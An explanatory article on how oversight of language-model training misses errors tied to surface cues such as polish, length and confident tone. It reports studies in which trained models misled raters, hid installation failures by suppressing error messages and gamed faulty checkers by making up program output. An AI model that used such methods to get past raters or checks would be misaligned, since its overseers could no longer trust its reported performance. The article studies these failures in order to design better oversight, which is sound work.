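# Oversight designs that make error detection less predictable from surface features

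## How checks on a model's answers become a training signal

Developers train language models partly on judgments of the models' own answers. A person, a second model or a small program grades an answer, and training then makes answers like the well-graded ones more common. The term *oversight* covers all of these graders and checks. Graders miss some kinds of errors more often than others, partly because of *surface cues*, which are features anyone can see without checking whether the answer is correct, such as its length, formatting, citations, tone or topic.

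Suppose a rater has three minutes to judge an answer about whether a supplement is safe alongside a common blood-pressure drug. The answer is 900 words long with neat headings, and most people would need more than three minutes to read it. Thirteen of its fourteen citations are fine, but the other study found the opposite of what the answer reports, and the advice depends on it. If the rater skims the answer and opens two of the sources at random, the chance of missing the bad one is twelve in fourteen, or six in seven. A rater who misses it sees two good citations and approves the answer. This is a *false pass*, a wrong answer that the check accepts.

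The limit of three minutes per answer comes from an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which 35 raters hired through the freelance site Upwork judged a model's answers to questions about long passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments, the units in which language models process text) and would take about 15 minutes to read. The raters saw the model's choice and its argument, and had to say which of two options was correct. When the answers came from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the raters were wrong 41 to 43 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

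### From ratings to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way to use such ratings to change a model. It starts with a model that developers have trained to predict text and then to answer questions.

The model generates two or more answers to each of many prompts, and the answers differ because generation involves some randomness. A rater reads a pair and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers then usually keep only which answer the rater preferred, not by how much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, explains that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer only has to be better than the one next to it, though, and sometimes both are wrong.

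Developers then fit a *reward model* to these preferences. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*. The standard version assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent predicted chance of being picked, and a lead of 2 points raises the chance to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If answer A leads by 2 points, the penalty is 0.13 when the rater picked A and 2.13 when the rater picked B, in which case training changes the scores a good deal.

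This formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If the rater preferred the drug answer to a shorter, plainer and correct one, the adjustment raises the wrong answer's score through whatever features of the text distinguish the two. The fourteen citations are a more obvious difference than the one misreported study.

In the last stage, the model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most set-ups add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No human reads the answers at this stage. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed, the reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts and the final stage used about 31,000 more. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", which seems right because the reward model imitates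 raters who were themselves approximating the truth.

### Model judges and automatic checkers

Developers often replace the human rater, and much of the experimental evidence on oversight comes from set-ups where they have done so.

One replacement is a *model judge*, a language model given the question, the answers and instructions for judging them. One early and influential set of instructions, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the judge not to let the order or length of the answers influence it, which suggests that both can. The appeal of a model judge is its price, which Lambert puts at under one cent per comparison in 2026, against a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, for a human. He also offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are biased but not very noisy. This is a drawback for error detection, because noise averages out over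 a hundred thousand labels and a consistent bias does not. Human mistakes may not average out either, since they can correlate across raters, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Model judges increasingly work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its ten items include requirements for exactly five artifacts, an air of mystery, engaging language and a consistent format. Only one item mentions accuracy, in the same sentence as clarity and good organization. A rubric like that rewards surface cues directly. The approach is now used for answers much like the one about the drug. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*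 (2026) trains a generator to write weighted criteria for each query and uses the weighted score of the finished research report as the reward.

The other replacement is an *automatic checker*, a program that tests the answer. For a question about the sum of all primes below 20, the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with 77, ignoring the reasoning before it. For code, it runs unit tests, which are small trials with known results. In Lambert's example, the model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the checker tests it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The reward is 1 if all three results are right and 0 otherwise. He considers models robust to over-optimization in such domains, and most developers use no reward model there. How robust they are depends on the tests. A function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for those three inputs and wrong results for every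 other input would also earn a reward of 1.

### Scoring answers against their group

Whatever supplies the scores, an algorithm has to convert them into changes in the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, and which has become "the workhorse for improving LLM reasoning ability", in the words of *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). The model generates a group of *G* answers to one prompt, and the check gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then computes each answer's *advantage*, which is how far the answer beats the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

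$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the answer more probable in future and a negative one makes it less probable. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 answers per question. A recent run on a small model, in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), used eight. With eight answers and a check that gives 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, the numbers come out like this:

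| Answers the check accepts | Average reward | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both correct | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| The same two, plus one false pass | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One, a false pass | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All eight | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a group holds two correct answers and six wrong ones, and the check misses one error. The missed answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, so training encourages that answer instead of discouraging it. The advantage of each correct answer falls by about a quarter.

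The problem is worse on a hard prompt where all eight answers are wrong and the check accepts one. That answer receives +2.65, the largest push in the table, partly because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out this division. The wrongly accepted answer then gets +0.875, compared with +0.625 for each accepted answer when three of the eight are accepted. But the original formula also gives +2.65 to a lone correct answer to a hard problem, and developers may well want to keep that.

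*RePO* (2025) notes that if all eight answers pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This holds whether the answers are all correct or all repeat the same false claim, because a check affects training only when it gives the answers different scores.

When the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In the drug answer, it therefore reinforces the sentence that misreports the fourteenth study as much as the sentences that report the other thirteen correctly.

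### Ordinary checks and deep checks

The three-minute rating, the model judge and the three-line test are all *ordinary checks*, the quick, routine judgments that supply most of the training signal. A *deep check* takes more time or work, and developers treat its result as close to the truth. Examples include a review by an expert with no time limit, a full test suite, and a review by a person who opens all fourteen sources.

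Ordinary checks are shallow mainly because there are so many answers to grade. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 training questions. With 64 answers per question, one pass through them produces about 9.2 million answers. Even shallow human ratings, at three minutes each, would take about 460,000 hours, or 230 people working for a year, and would cost 9.2 million dollars at one dollar per rating.

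Casper and colleagues observe that developers often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners. This incentive makes the problem worse, but I would not put too much weight on laziness.

 

Wen and colleagues paid their question-answering raters $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, but the raters' accuracy was still close to chance.

Lack of expertise is harder to fix than lack of time, because a slow check by someone without the relevant knowledge can be nearly as shallow as a fast one. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

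The programming half of the experiment by Wen and colleagues measured the gap between the two kinds of check. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. The benchmark's own suite, which people wrote without time pressure, averages 34 tests per problem. To approximate the human raters with an automatic training reward, the researchers used only the two simplest tests from each suite. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one human's verdicts and another's. The full suite, which served as the measure of whether a program was actually correct, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human verdicts.

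Deep checks on every answer are impractical, so designers of oversight can either distribute a limited number of them or make ordinary checks depend less on appearances. *Random deep audits* apply a deep check to a randomly chosen fraction of accepted answers. *Stratified spot-checks* set that fraction, the *audit rate*, separately for each subject or difficulty level, and raise it where ordinary checks do badly. *Critic models* write criticisms of an answer for the rater or judge to read before deciding. *Blinding* removes or masks cues such as formatting and citations before the evaluator sees the answer. All four are meant to flatten the *detection pattern*, which is how a check's chance of catching an error varies with surface cues.

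These oversight designs guard against *reward hacking*, a rise in the measured reward during training without a matching rise in what developers meant the reward to measure. Suppose that early in training 50 of every 100 answers pass the ordinary check, 40 of them correct and 10 of them false passes. Later 65 pass, but still only 40 of them are correct. The average reward has risen by 30 percent, entirely because of false passes. A developer who watches only the reward cannot distinguish this run from one in which the 15 additional passing answers are correct.

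## What it means for error detection to follow surface cues

A check's *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that it catches. This rate can differ a good deal between wrong answers that look different, so it helps to write it as a function of a surface cue *z*, such as a confident tone:

$$d(z) = P(\text{the check catches the answer} \mid \text{the answer is wrong and has cue } z)$$

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) allows a rough estimate of how error detection by human raters varies with an answer's tone. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, then marked the answers that contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. Crowdworkers reported errors in 7.1 percent of the cautious answers, and the researchers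 found them in 12.5 percent. For authoritative answers, the figures were 2.2 and 24.6 percent. Even if every error they reported was real, crowdworkers caught only about 57 percent of the errors in cautious answers and 9 percent of those in authoritative ones.

The researchers' subset held 300 answers across five sets of instructions, so each error rate is based on about 60 answers and perhaps a dozen errors. The exact figures could be far off, but a sixfold difference is large. Other cues matter less. When the instructions asked for simple or complex language, the same calculation gives ceilings of 20 and 24 percent.

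### Measuring the pattern

Suppose rater A catches 80 percent of the errors in plain answers and 40 percent of those in polished ones, while rater B catches 60 percent of both. If 50 errors are in plain answers and 50 in polished ones, both raters catch 60 of the 100, so telling them apart requires a measure other than the overall detection rate.

The simplest measure is the gap in detection rates between the best-checked and worst-checked cues, which is 40 points for A and zero for B. It is easy to explain but unreliable when there are many cues and few errors. If a rater catches 60 percent of errors for every cue, and a researcher tests ten cues with 20 errors each, chance alone will produce a gap of about 34 points.

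The variance uses all the cues and gives more weight to common ones. If *p(z)* is the share of errors that carry cue *z*, and $\bar{d}$ is the overall detection rate, then

$$\text{Var}(d) = \sum_z p(z)\,\bigl(d(z) - \bar{d}\bigr)^2$$

Rater A's variance is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical distance of 20 percentage points from the average. If all the errors move into polished answers, the weights shift and A's variance drops to zero, even though A has not changed. Anyone who tracks the variance during training therefore needs to keep the weights fixed, for instance at their values before training began.

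A third approach is to train a small classifier to predict which errors the rater caught, using only the cues. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random caught error above a random missed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rater A caught 60 errors, 40 of them in plain answers, and missed 40, 30 of them in polished answers, which gives a score of 0.71. Rater B's score is 0.5.

The classifier can also find patterns that involve several cues at once. A rater might catch 80 percent of errors in short plain answers and long polished ones, but 40 percent in short polished answers and long plain ones. If the four kinds are equally common, the detection rate is 60 percent for short, long, plain and polished answers. The gap and the variance are then both zero when measured one cue at a time, but a classifier that can combine length and polish scores 0.71.

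All of these measures require a set of known errors, which researchers can find with deep checks or plant deliberately. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several models and two commercial review tools check the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Planting errors makes the misses easy to count, but planted errors may differ from the ones that authors or models make on their own, and Litvak leaves open how closely the 100 planted errors resemble those in real papers.

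*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring d(z) directly for model judges. Li and colleagues planted an error in one of two answers, asked seven judges to pick the better answer, and repeated the test with the same error in a polished version and in a version padded to about twice the length. On 245 hard items, Llama-3.3-70B was right on both the plain and polished versions 74 percent of the time, but on both the plain and padded versions only 32 percent of the time. If the two figures cover the same items, padding must have turned at least 42 percent of the verdicts from right to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85 percent on both measures. These items exaggerate the problem, because Li and colleagues selected only items that had fooled at least one judge. On the full set of 2,092 items, most judges scored above 90 percent on most measures.

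### What happens when the errors move

The difference between raters A and B starts to matter once a model trains on their verdicts. If the model keeps making 100 errors but more of them are in polished answers, the raters catch the following numbers:

| Errors in plain answers | Errors in polished answers | Rater A catches | Rater B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 25 | 75 | 50 | 60 |
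| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Rater A's false passes rise from 40 to 60, although the model is no less accurate than before.

Training can shift a model's errors toward polished ones even if the model has no such goal and no information about the rater. If Rater A passes 20 percent of wrong plain answers and 60 percent of wrong polished ones, training rewards the polished ones three times as often. In a toy model where each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of wrong answer by its pass rate, the polished share of errors rises from 50 percent to 75, then 90, then 96. If Rater B passes 40 percent of both kinds, the share stays at 50 percent. Real training takes much smaller steps and also rewards correct answers, but the same kind of selection operates.

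*Decorrelation* is any change to oversight that makes d(z) vary less with *z*. It doesn't always improve detection. A rater who catches 80 percent of errors in plain answers and 60 percent in polished ones is less even than rater B, but does at least as well on both. Rater A could become perfectly even by getting careless with plain answers and catching 40 percent of errors in both kinds. Decorrelation protects against errors moving to where d(z) is low only if it raises those low values.

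### Accuracy, noise and taste

Reducing the model's error rate does not decorrelate error detection from surface features. If the model makes half as many mistakes, rater A still catches 80 percent of them in plain answers and 40 percent in polished ones. Making the rater more accurate doesn't necessarily decorrelate detection either. Raising A's two rates to 90 and 50 percent would be very useful, but the gap would still be 40 points.

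Random noise is a more awkward case because it does flatten d(z). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as checker mistakes that, given whether the answer is correct, do not depend on the question or the answer, whereas systematic errors do. If a random 10 percent of rater A's verdicts flip, A's detection rates become 74 and 42 percent, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. A rater who flips a coin for every answer has no gap, so no classifier could predict which errors that rater will catch, but the verdicts are worthless.

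The coin-flipper also rejects half of all correct answers, which d(z) does not measure. Youden's *J* is the share of wrong answers a rater rejects minus the share of correct answers the rater rejects, so it is zero for the coin-flipper. If rater A rejects 10 percent of correct answers, *J* is 0.7 for plain answers and 0.3 for polished ones, and the random flips reduce these to 0.56 and 0.24. If d(z) becomes flatter but *J* falls everywhere, the flattening is probably just noise.

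A rater may also like a style for its own sake. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, studied seven sets of human preferences after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. On the chat-comparison site LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's predicted chance of winning by 19 points at equal length. A rater who gives each answer a separate verdict on correctness could share this preference and still have a flat d(z).

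In side-by-side comparisons, a rater's taste for polish is harder to separate from their ability to detect errors. Suppose that correctness and polish are each worth one point to a rater in the formula that reward models use. The rater then picks a correct plain answer over a wrong plain one 73 percent of the time, but over a wrong polished one only 50 percent of the time. The taste for polish makes the rater's choices catch errors less often when the wrong answer is polished.

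### Errors that a flat pattern misses

A rater who never opens a source will miss a misreported study whether the answer is plain or polished. If all of a model's errors were like this, d(z) would be zero for every cue, and therefore flat. Li and colleagues count a judge as robust only if it is right about both versions of an item, so a judge that is wrong about both gets no credit for consistency.

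Most raters catch some types of error and miss others. In one test in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), a model evaluator missed 10 percent of planted coherence errors and 98 percent of planted sequence errors. Every system missed seven of the errors that Litvak planted, all of them omissions made by deleting information from a paper. An omission is not a surface cue, because noticing it requires checking. If training shifts a model's errors from false statements to omissions, making d(z) flat across tone, length and formatting will not help.

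### Cues that deserve trust

Sometimes a surface cue does indicate quality. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for coding jobs with short written proposals, and Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each proposal matched the job. Before language models were widespread, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it took effort and predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted this. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52 percent after the site introduced an AI writing tool. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) similarly argues that readers could reasonably take fluent writing as a good sign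 while it took effort to produce.

Raters who ignore a reliable cue catch fewer errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers with citations are wrong, compared with 200 of 1,000 answers without them. A rater who has time to check half the answers thoroughly will catch 200 errors by checking only the uncited ones, and about 125 by choosing at random. Following the cue is better here, even though it makes d(z) as uneven as possible, at 100 percent for uncited answers and zero for cited ones. But if training later moves all 250 errors into cited answers, the rater who follows the cue will catch none, and random choice will still catch about 125. The case for a flat d(z) depends on the verdicts feeding back into training, so someone who is only evaluating a finished model should probably follow the cue.

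A cue can also help a rater find errors. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), an AI had to find the best price in a range but tried only one. Eight of nine business users noticed this when the AI's explanation was clearly formatted, compared with five of ten in a preliminary study. The samples are small, and formatting made no substantial difference for other flaws, but a clear list of steps plausibly makes a missing step easier to see.

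### The argument and its weak points

The case for decorrelation rests on four premises, the first of which is that error detection varies with surface cues. The results on tone and padding support this, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) adds that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One likely reason is that readers mentally repair flawed answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who filled gaps and resolved contradictions in fluent answers instead of marking them down.

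A cue may accompany errors that are harder to find without causing the difficulty. Hosking and colleagues' instructions changed the errors along with the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims. If authoritative answers happen to contain subtler mistakes, adopting the tone alone would not make a model's errors harder to find. The padding test avoids this problem by keeping the planted error the same, but it covers only model judges. Movva and colleagues also point out that a feature does not have to cause people's choices for a model to learn it. A reward model trained on raters' choices could therefore teach the final model an authoritative tone that never misled the raters.

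The next premise is that the model can represent the relevant cues easily. This seems a safe assumption for length and formatting. Movva and colleagues predicted human preferences from an average of four active, readable features per pair of answers, scoring 0.672 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A reward model given the full text scored 0.766. These were preferences on subjective questions, so the result shows that simple features can predict ratings, but not that they can predict missed errors.

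A model can hide its errors in polished answers without identifying which ones are wrong, because it can polish every answer. All of its errors will then be in polished answers, where rater A catches 40 percent of them. The user chooses the topic, however, and a model cannot turn a medical question into a legal one. Its errors can shift between topics only if it improves where checks are good and stagnates or gets worse where they are poor.

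The argument also assumes that training shifts errors into forms raters miss instead of fixing them, and this is the premise that most needs experiments. Correct answers usually earn more than well-disguised wrong ones. If rater A accepts 90 percent of correct answers, a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for a polished wrong answer and 0.2 for a plain wrong one. Where the model can easily learn the right answer, training should favor it. Egashira and colleagues also found that rare habits exploiting a faulty checker disappeared if they tended to accompany wrong answers.

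Polish is fairly common and doesn't make answers less correct. Some questions are also too hard for the model to answer correctly. On those questions, every rewarded answer is a wrong answer that passed review, so only changes in style can increase the model's reward.

The last premise, that flattening d(z) removes the reward for moving errors, is true only for the cues that the designer has flattened. A model could still exploit a cue that nobody measured. Random deep audits are attractive partly because they do not require a list of cues. Even a perfectly flat pattern leaves some reward for being wrong. Rater B passes 40 percent of errors however they look, so if B rejects admissions of ignorance, a model that cannot find the right answer will do better by guessing than by admitting that it does not know.

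### Deceptive inflation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a closely related problem, in which the evaluator sees only part of what a model did. In the main example, an AI agent must install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees a log of the results. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the evaluator considers hiding unlikely, a log with no mention of the installation looks better than one with an error message, and training favors the command that hides errors. If the evaluator is suspicious enough, training no longer favors that command. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the agent's behavior switched exactly where the theory predicted.

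The formal definition compares two ways of acting, or *policies*. Let *G* be the true value of what happened and *G*<sub>obs</sub> the value that the evaluator would expect from what they saw. The overestimation error is

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G)$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher. The first condition means that the evaluator errs more in the policy's favor, and the second means that the policy's overall behavior makes it look better.

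This corresponds loosely to d(z). If a wrong answer is worth 0 and the evaluator values every accepted answer at 1, the average overestimation error for wrong answers with cue *z* is 1 − d(z). When the errors shift to polished answers, rater A's average overestimation error rises from 0.4 to 0.6 per wrong answer. If correct answers still pass as often as before, the model's apparent performance also rises, and the new model shows deceptive inflation relative to the old one. With rater B, neither the average overestimation error nor the apparent performance changes.

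Despite its name, deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave Filan the example of a child who sweeps dirt under the couch so that the house looks clean. The child presumably means to hide the dirt, but Emmons said that the definition deliberately ignores what happens inside the agent, and that finding the trick by trial and error is enough.

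The paper's central theorem assumes that each situation always looks the same to the evaluator and that the number of comparisons to learn from is unlimited. Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, *overjustification* or both. Overjustification means correcting an evaluator's low opinion at the expense of the actual task. In Emmons's example, a child carries a broom through the living room, where the parents are watching television, just to show that the cleaning is under way.

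*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a worse policy can look at least as good as the best one only if the evaluator's error favors it by at least the true difference in their value. For example, if the policy is worth two points less, the error must favor it by at least two points. That error can come from overrating the worse policy or underrating the best one.

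Making evaluators more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, successful installations produce no message by default, so an evaluator who distrusts silence pushes the agent to produce long, unwanted logs. A rater who distrusts every claim without a citation could have a similar effect on a model's answers.

Another option is to give the learning system information about what the evaluator could see and how they interpret it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behavior, and the method found the best behavior in three. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler version for some settings, in which the reward model takes as input only what the human saw. In the simulated case where Lang and colleagues' method failed, a successful installation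 looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore gave no information about how much they would mind the suppression, so the agent still had an incentive to hide errors even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

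## Whether training moves errors to where checks miss them

When a check misses some errors, training can make a model more accurate, move its errors to where the check misses them, or do some of each. To find out which happens, researchers need to know both the right answers and the check's mistakes. Egashira and colleagues knew both because they used arithmetic problems and built the faults into the check themselves. Their models worked out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and a program compared each final answer with the correct one. The program had a different fault in each training run.

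The main runs used two openly available models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. At each of 500 steps, the model gave four answers to each of 64 new sums, and an algorithm close to GRPO compared the four. Only programs evaluated the answers.

Some of the faulty checkers made random mistakes, such as accepting half of all wrong answers. Others followed a pattern, with one accepting every answer that contained the word "Certainly", another every answer that contained "python", and a third every answer within 10 percent of the correct result. The random checker has a flat d(z) of 50 percent, while the "python" checker catches every wrong answer except those that contain the word.

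After training, each model answered 500 new questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Checker's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common math format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
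| Accepts wrong answers within 10 percent | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts wrong answers with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts wrong answers with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random mistakes mostly just delayed learning. OLMo's 80 percent is a partial exception, though it may still have been catching up when training stopped.

Rejections that followed a pattern also only delayed the models' improvement, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both then got better at arithmetic.

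False passes that followed a pattern did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-pass rate rose to almost 100 percent by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, which left little to learn from, and accuracy plateaued. Qwen had still gone from 21 to 69 percent correct, so training had fixed many of its errors, but the checker would miss most of those that remained.

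The two keywords led to very different results because each came with a different habit. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote something like a computer program and made up its output. One such response gave −33.0534 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637. Training kept rewarding this habit until the models could hardly do the task, which the researchers call collapse.

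### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a phrase *t*. They score each answer with a perfect checker, compute its advantage over the other answers to the same question, and average this over the set $S_t$ of answers that contain the phrase:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Suppose two of four answers are correct. The correct ones then have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of 0.33, while a phrase that appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of −0.33.

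The researchers picked 51 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5 to 15 percent of OLMo's answers before training. For each phrase, they trained a copy of the model for up to 300 steps with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. These four phrases show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
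| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tended to accompany correct answers spread along with good arithmetic and led to a plateau. "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the trained model kept repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" also tended to accompany wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the model dropped it, then learned almost normally. One likely reason is that a rare phrase has fewer chances to earn a reward. If the phrases were spread evenly, "reason step by" would appear in about 42 percent of groups of four answers, and "let me verify" in about 22 percent.

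The checker's error rate at the start predicts little of this. "Reason step by" and "to the result" were almost equally common, but the "reason step by" run ended at 2 percent correct and the "to the result" run at 68. Youden's *J* is no better a predictor. A checker that accepts a random half of wrong answers has a *J* of 0.5, and OLMo reached 87 percent with it. The "reason step by" checker caught errors unevenly. It accepted at most about 15 percent of wrong answers at the start, so its *J* was at least 0.85, but the model trained with it collapsed.

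Another test supports the same point without using keywords. The researchers changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This halved the range of accepted errors, so the initial false-pass rate fell, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided range probably teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

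Partial flattening can also help. When the "python" fault was active 80 percent of the time, the detection rate for those answers rose from zero to 20 percent, and neither model collapsed completely. When the fault was active half the time, both models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. Results for "Certainly" and for near misses also improved as the fault became less frequent, and an occasional perfect check helped in some runs.

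How much harm a fault does also depends on how easily the model can trigger it. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a range of lengths, the false-pass rate usually stayed below 30 percent, and the main effect was a delay. Wide ranges were easier to exploit, as were ranges around 300 tokens, the length that answers already tended toward. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", so the fault triggered by that word had no effect. The same model collapsed under most of the near-miss faults, which had caused only plateaus in the other models. A developer therefore cannot judge a checker's faults without considering the model that will train on it.

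The main results held across three repeats and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. The faults were artificial, though, and a checker that accepts anything containing "python" is much cruder than a tired rater. Every question also had one correct answer that a model could learn to find, which should make it easier for training to produce accurate answers despite the faults.

### Human raters before and after training

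Wen and colleagues tested whether training has a similar effect on people's ability to catch errors. They had 35 raters judge answers on a reading task and ten programmers judge answers on a programming task, with 250 questions per task. The answers came from a model before and after reinforcement learning, and the raters and programmers didn't know which version wrote them.

For reading questions, the researchers trained a model based on Llama-2-7B in two ways. One run used a reward model that imitated human judgments of arguments about the reading passages, and the other used a general reward model trained on LMArena votes. For programming, they trained a model based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B and rewarded it if its program passed the two simplest tests.

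| Set-up | Rise in human approval (points) | False-pass rate before | False-pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly changed. The false-pass rates, which rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points, cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. The raters did not put in less effort either. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained than before. The evidence is weakest for programming, where the change in raters' error rates was only just statistically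 significant (p = 0.049).

The raters' comments suggest that training made the reading model's arguments more consistent. Before training, it sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Raters also found its invented quotes and statistics more convincing after training. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Those from the trained model could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, although the model had never seen these tests. One such program passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent.

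The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code relied more on their own tests, which were few and simple.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, using the true answers and the full test suites. Accuracy rose, and the false-pass rate rose much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase in false passes in the main experiment.

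### The dispute over the reading results

Other researchers later inspected the code and found that the reading model had seen only about the first 482 tokens of each story. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 89 percent of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward models had not seen the stories at all, so they could judge whether an argument sounded right but could not check it against the text.

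The critics then fixed the set-up that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy passed 70 percent. When the critics shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text was not the only cause of the original result, and the critics did not test whether the new model or the new prompts made the difference.

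They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. The broader sense of the term would also include runs where the reward rose but accuracy stayed near chance.

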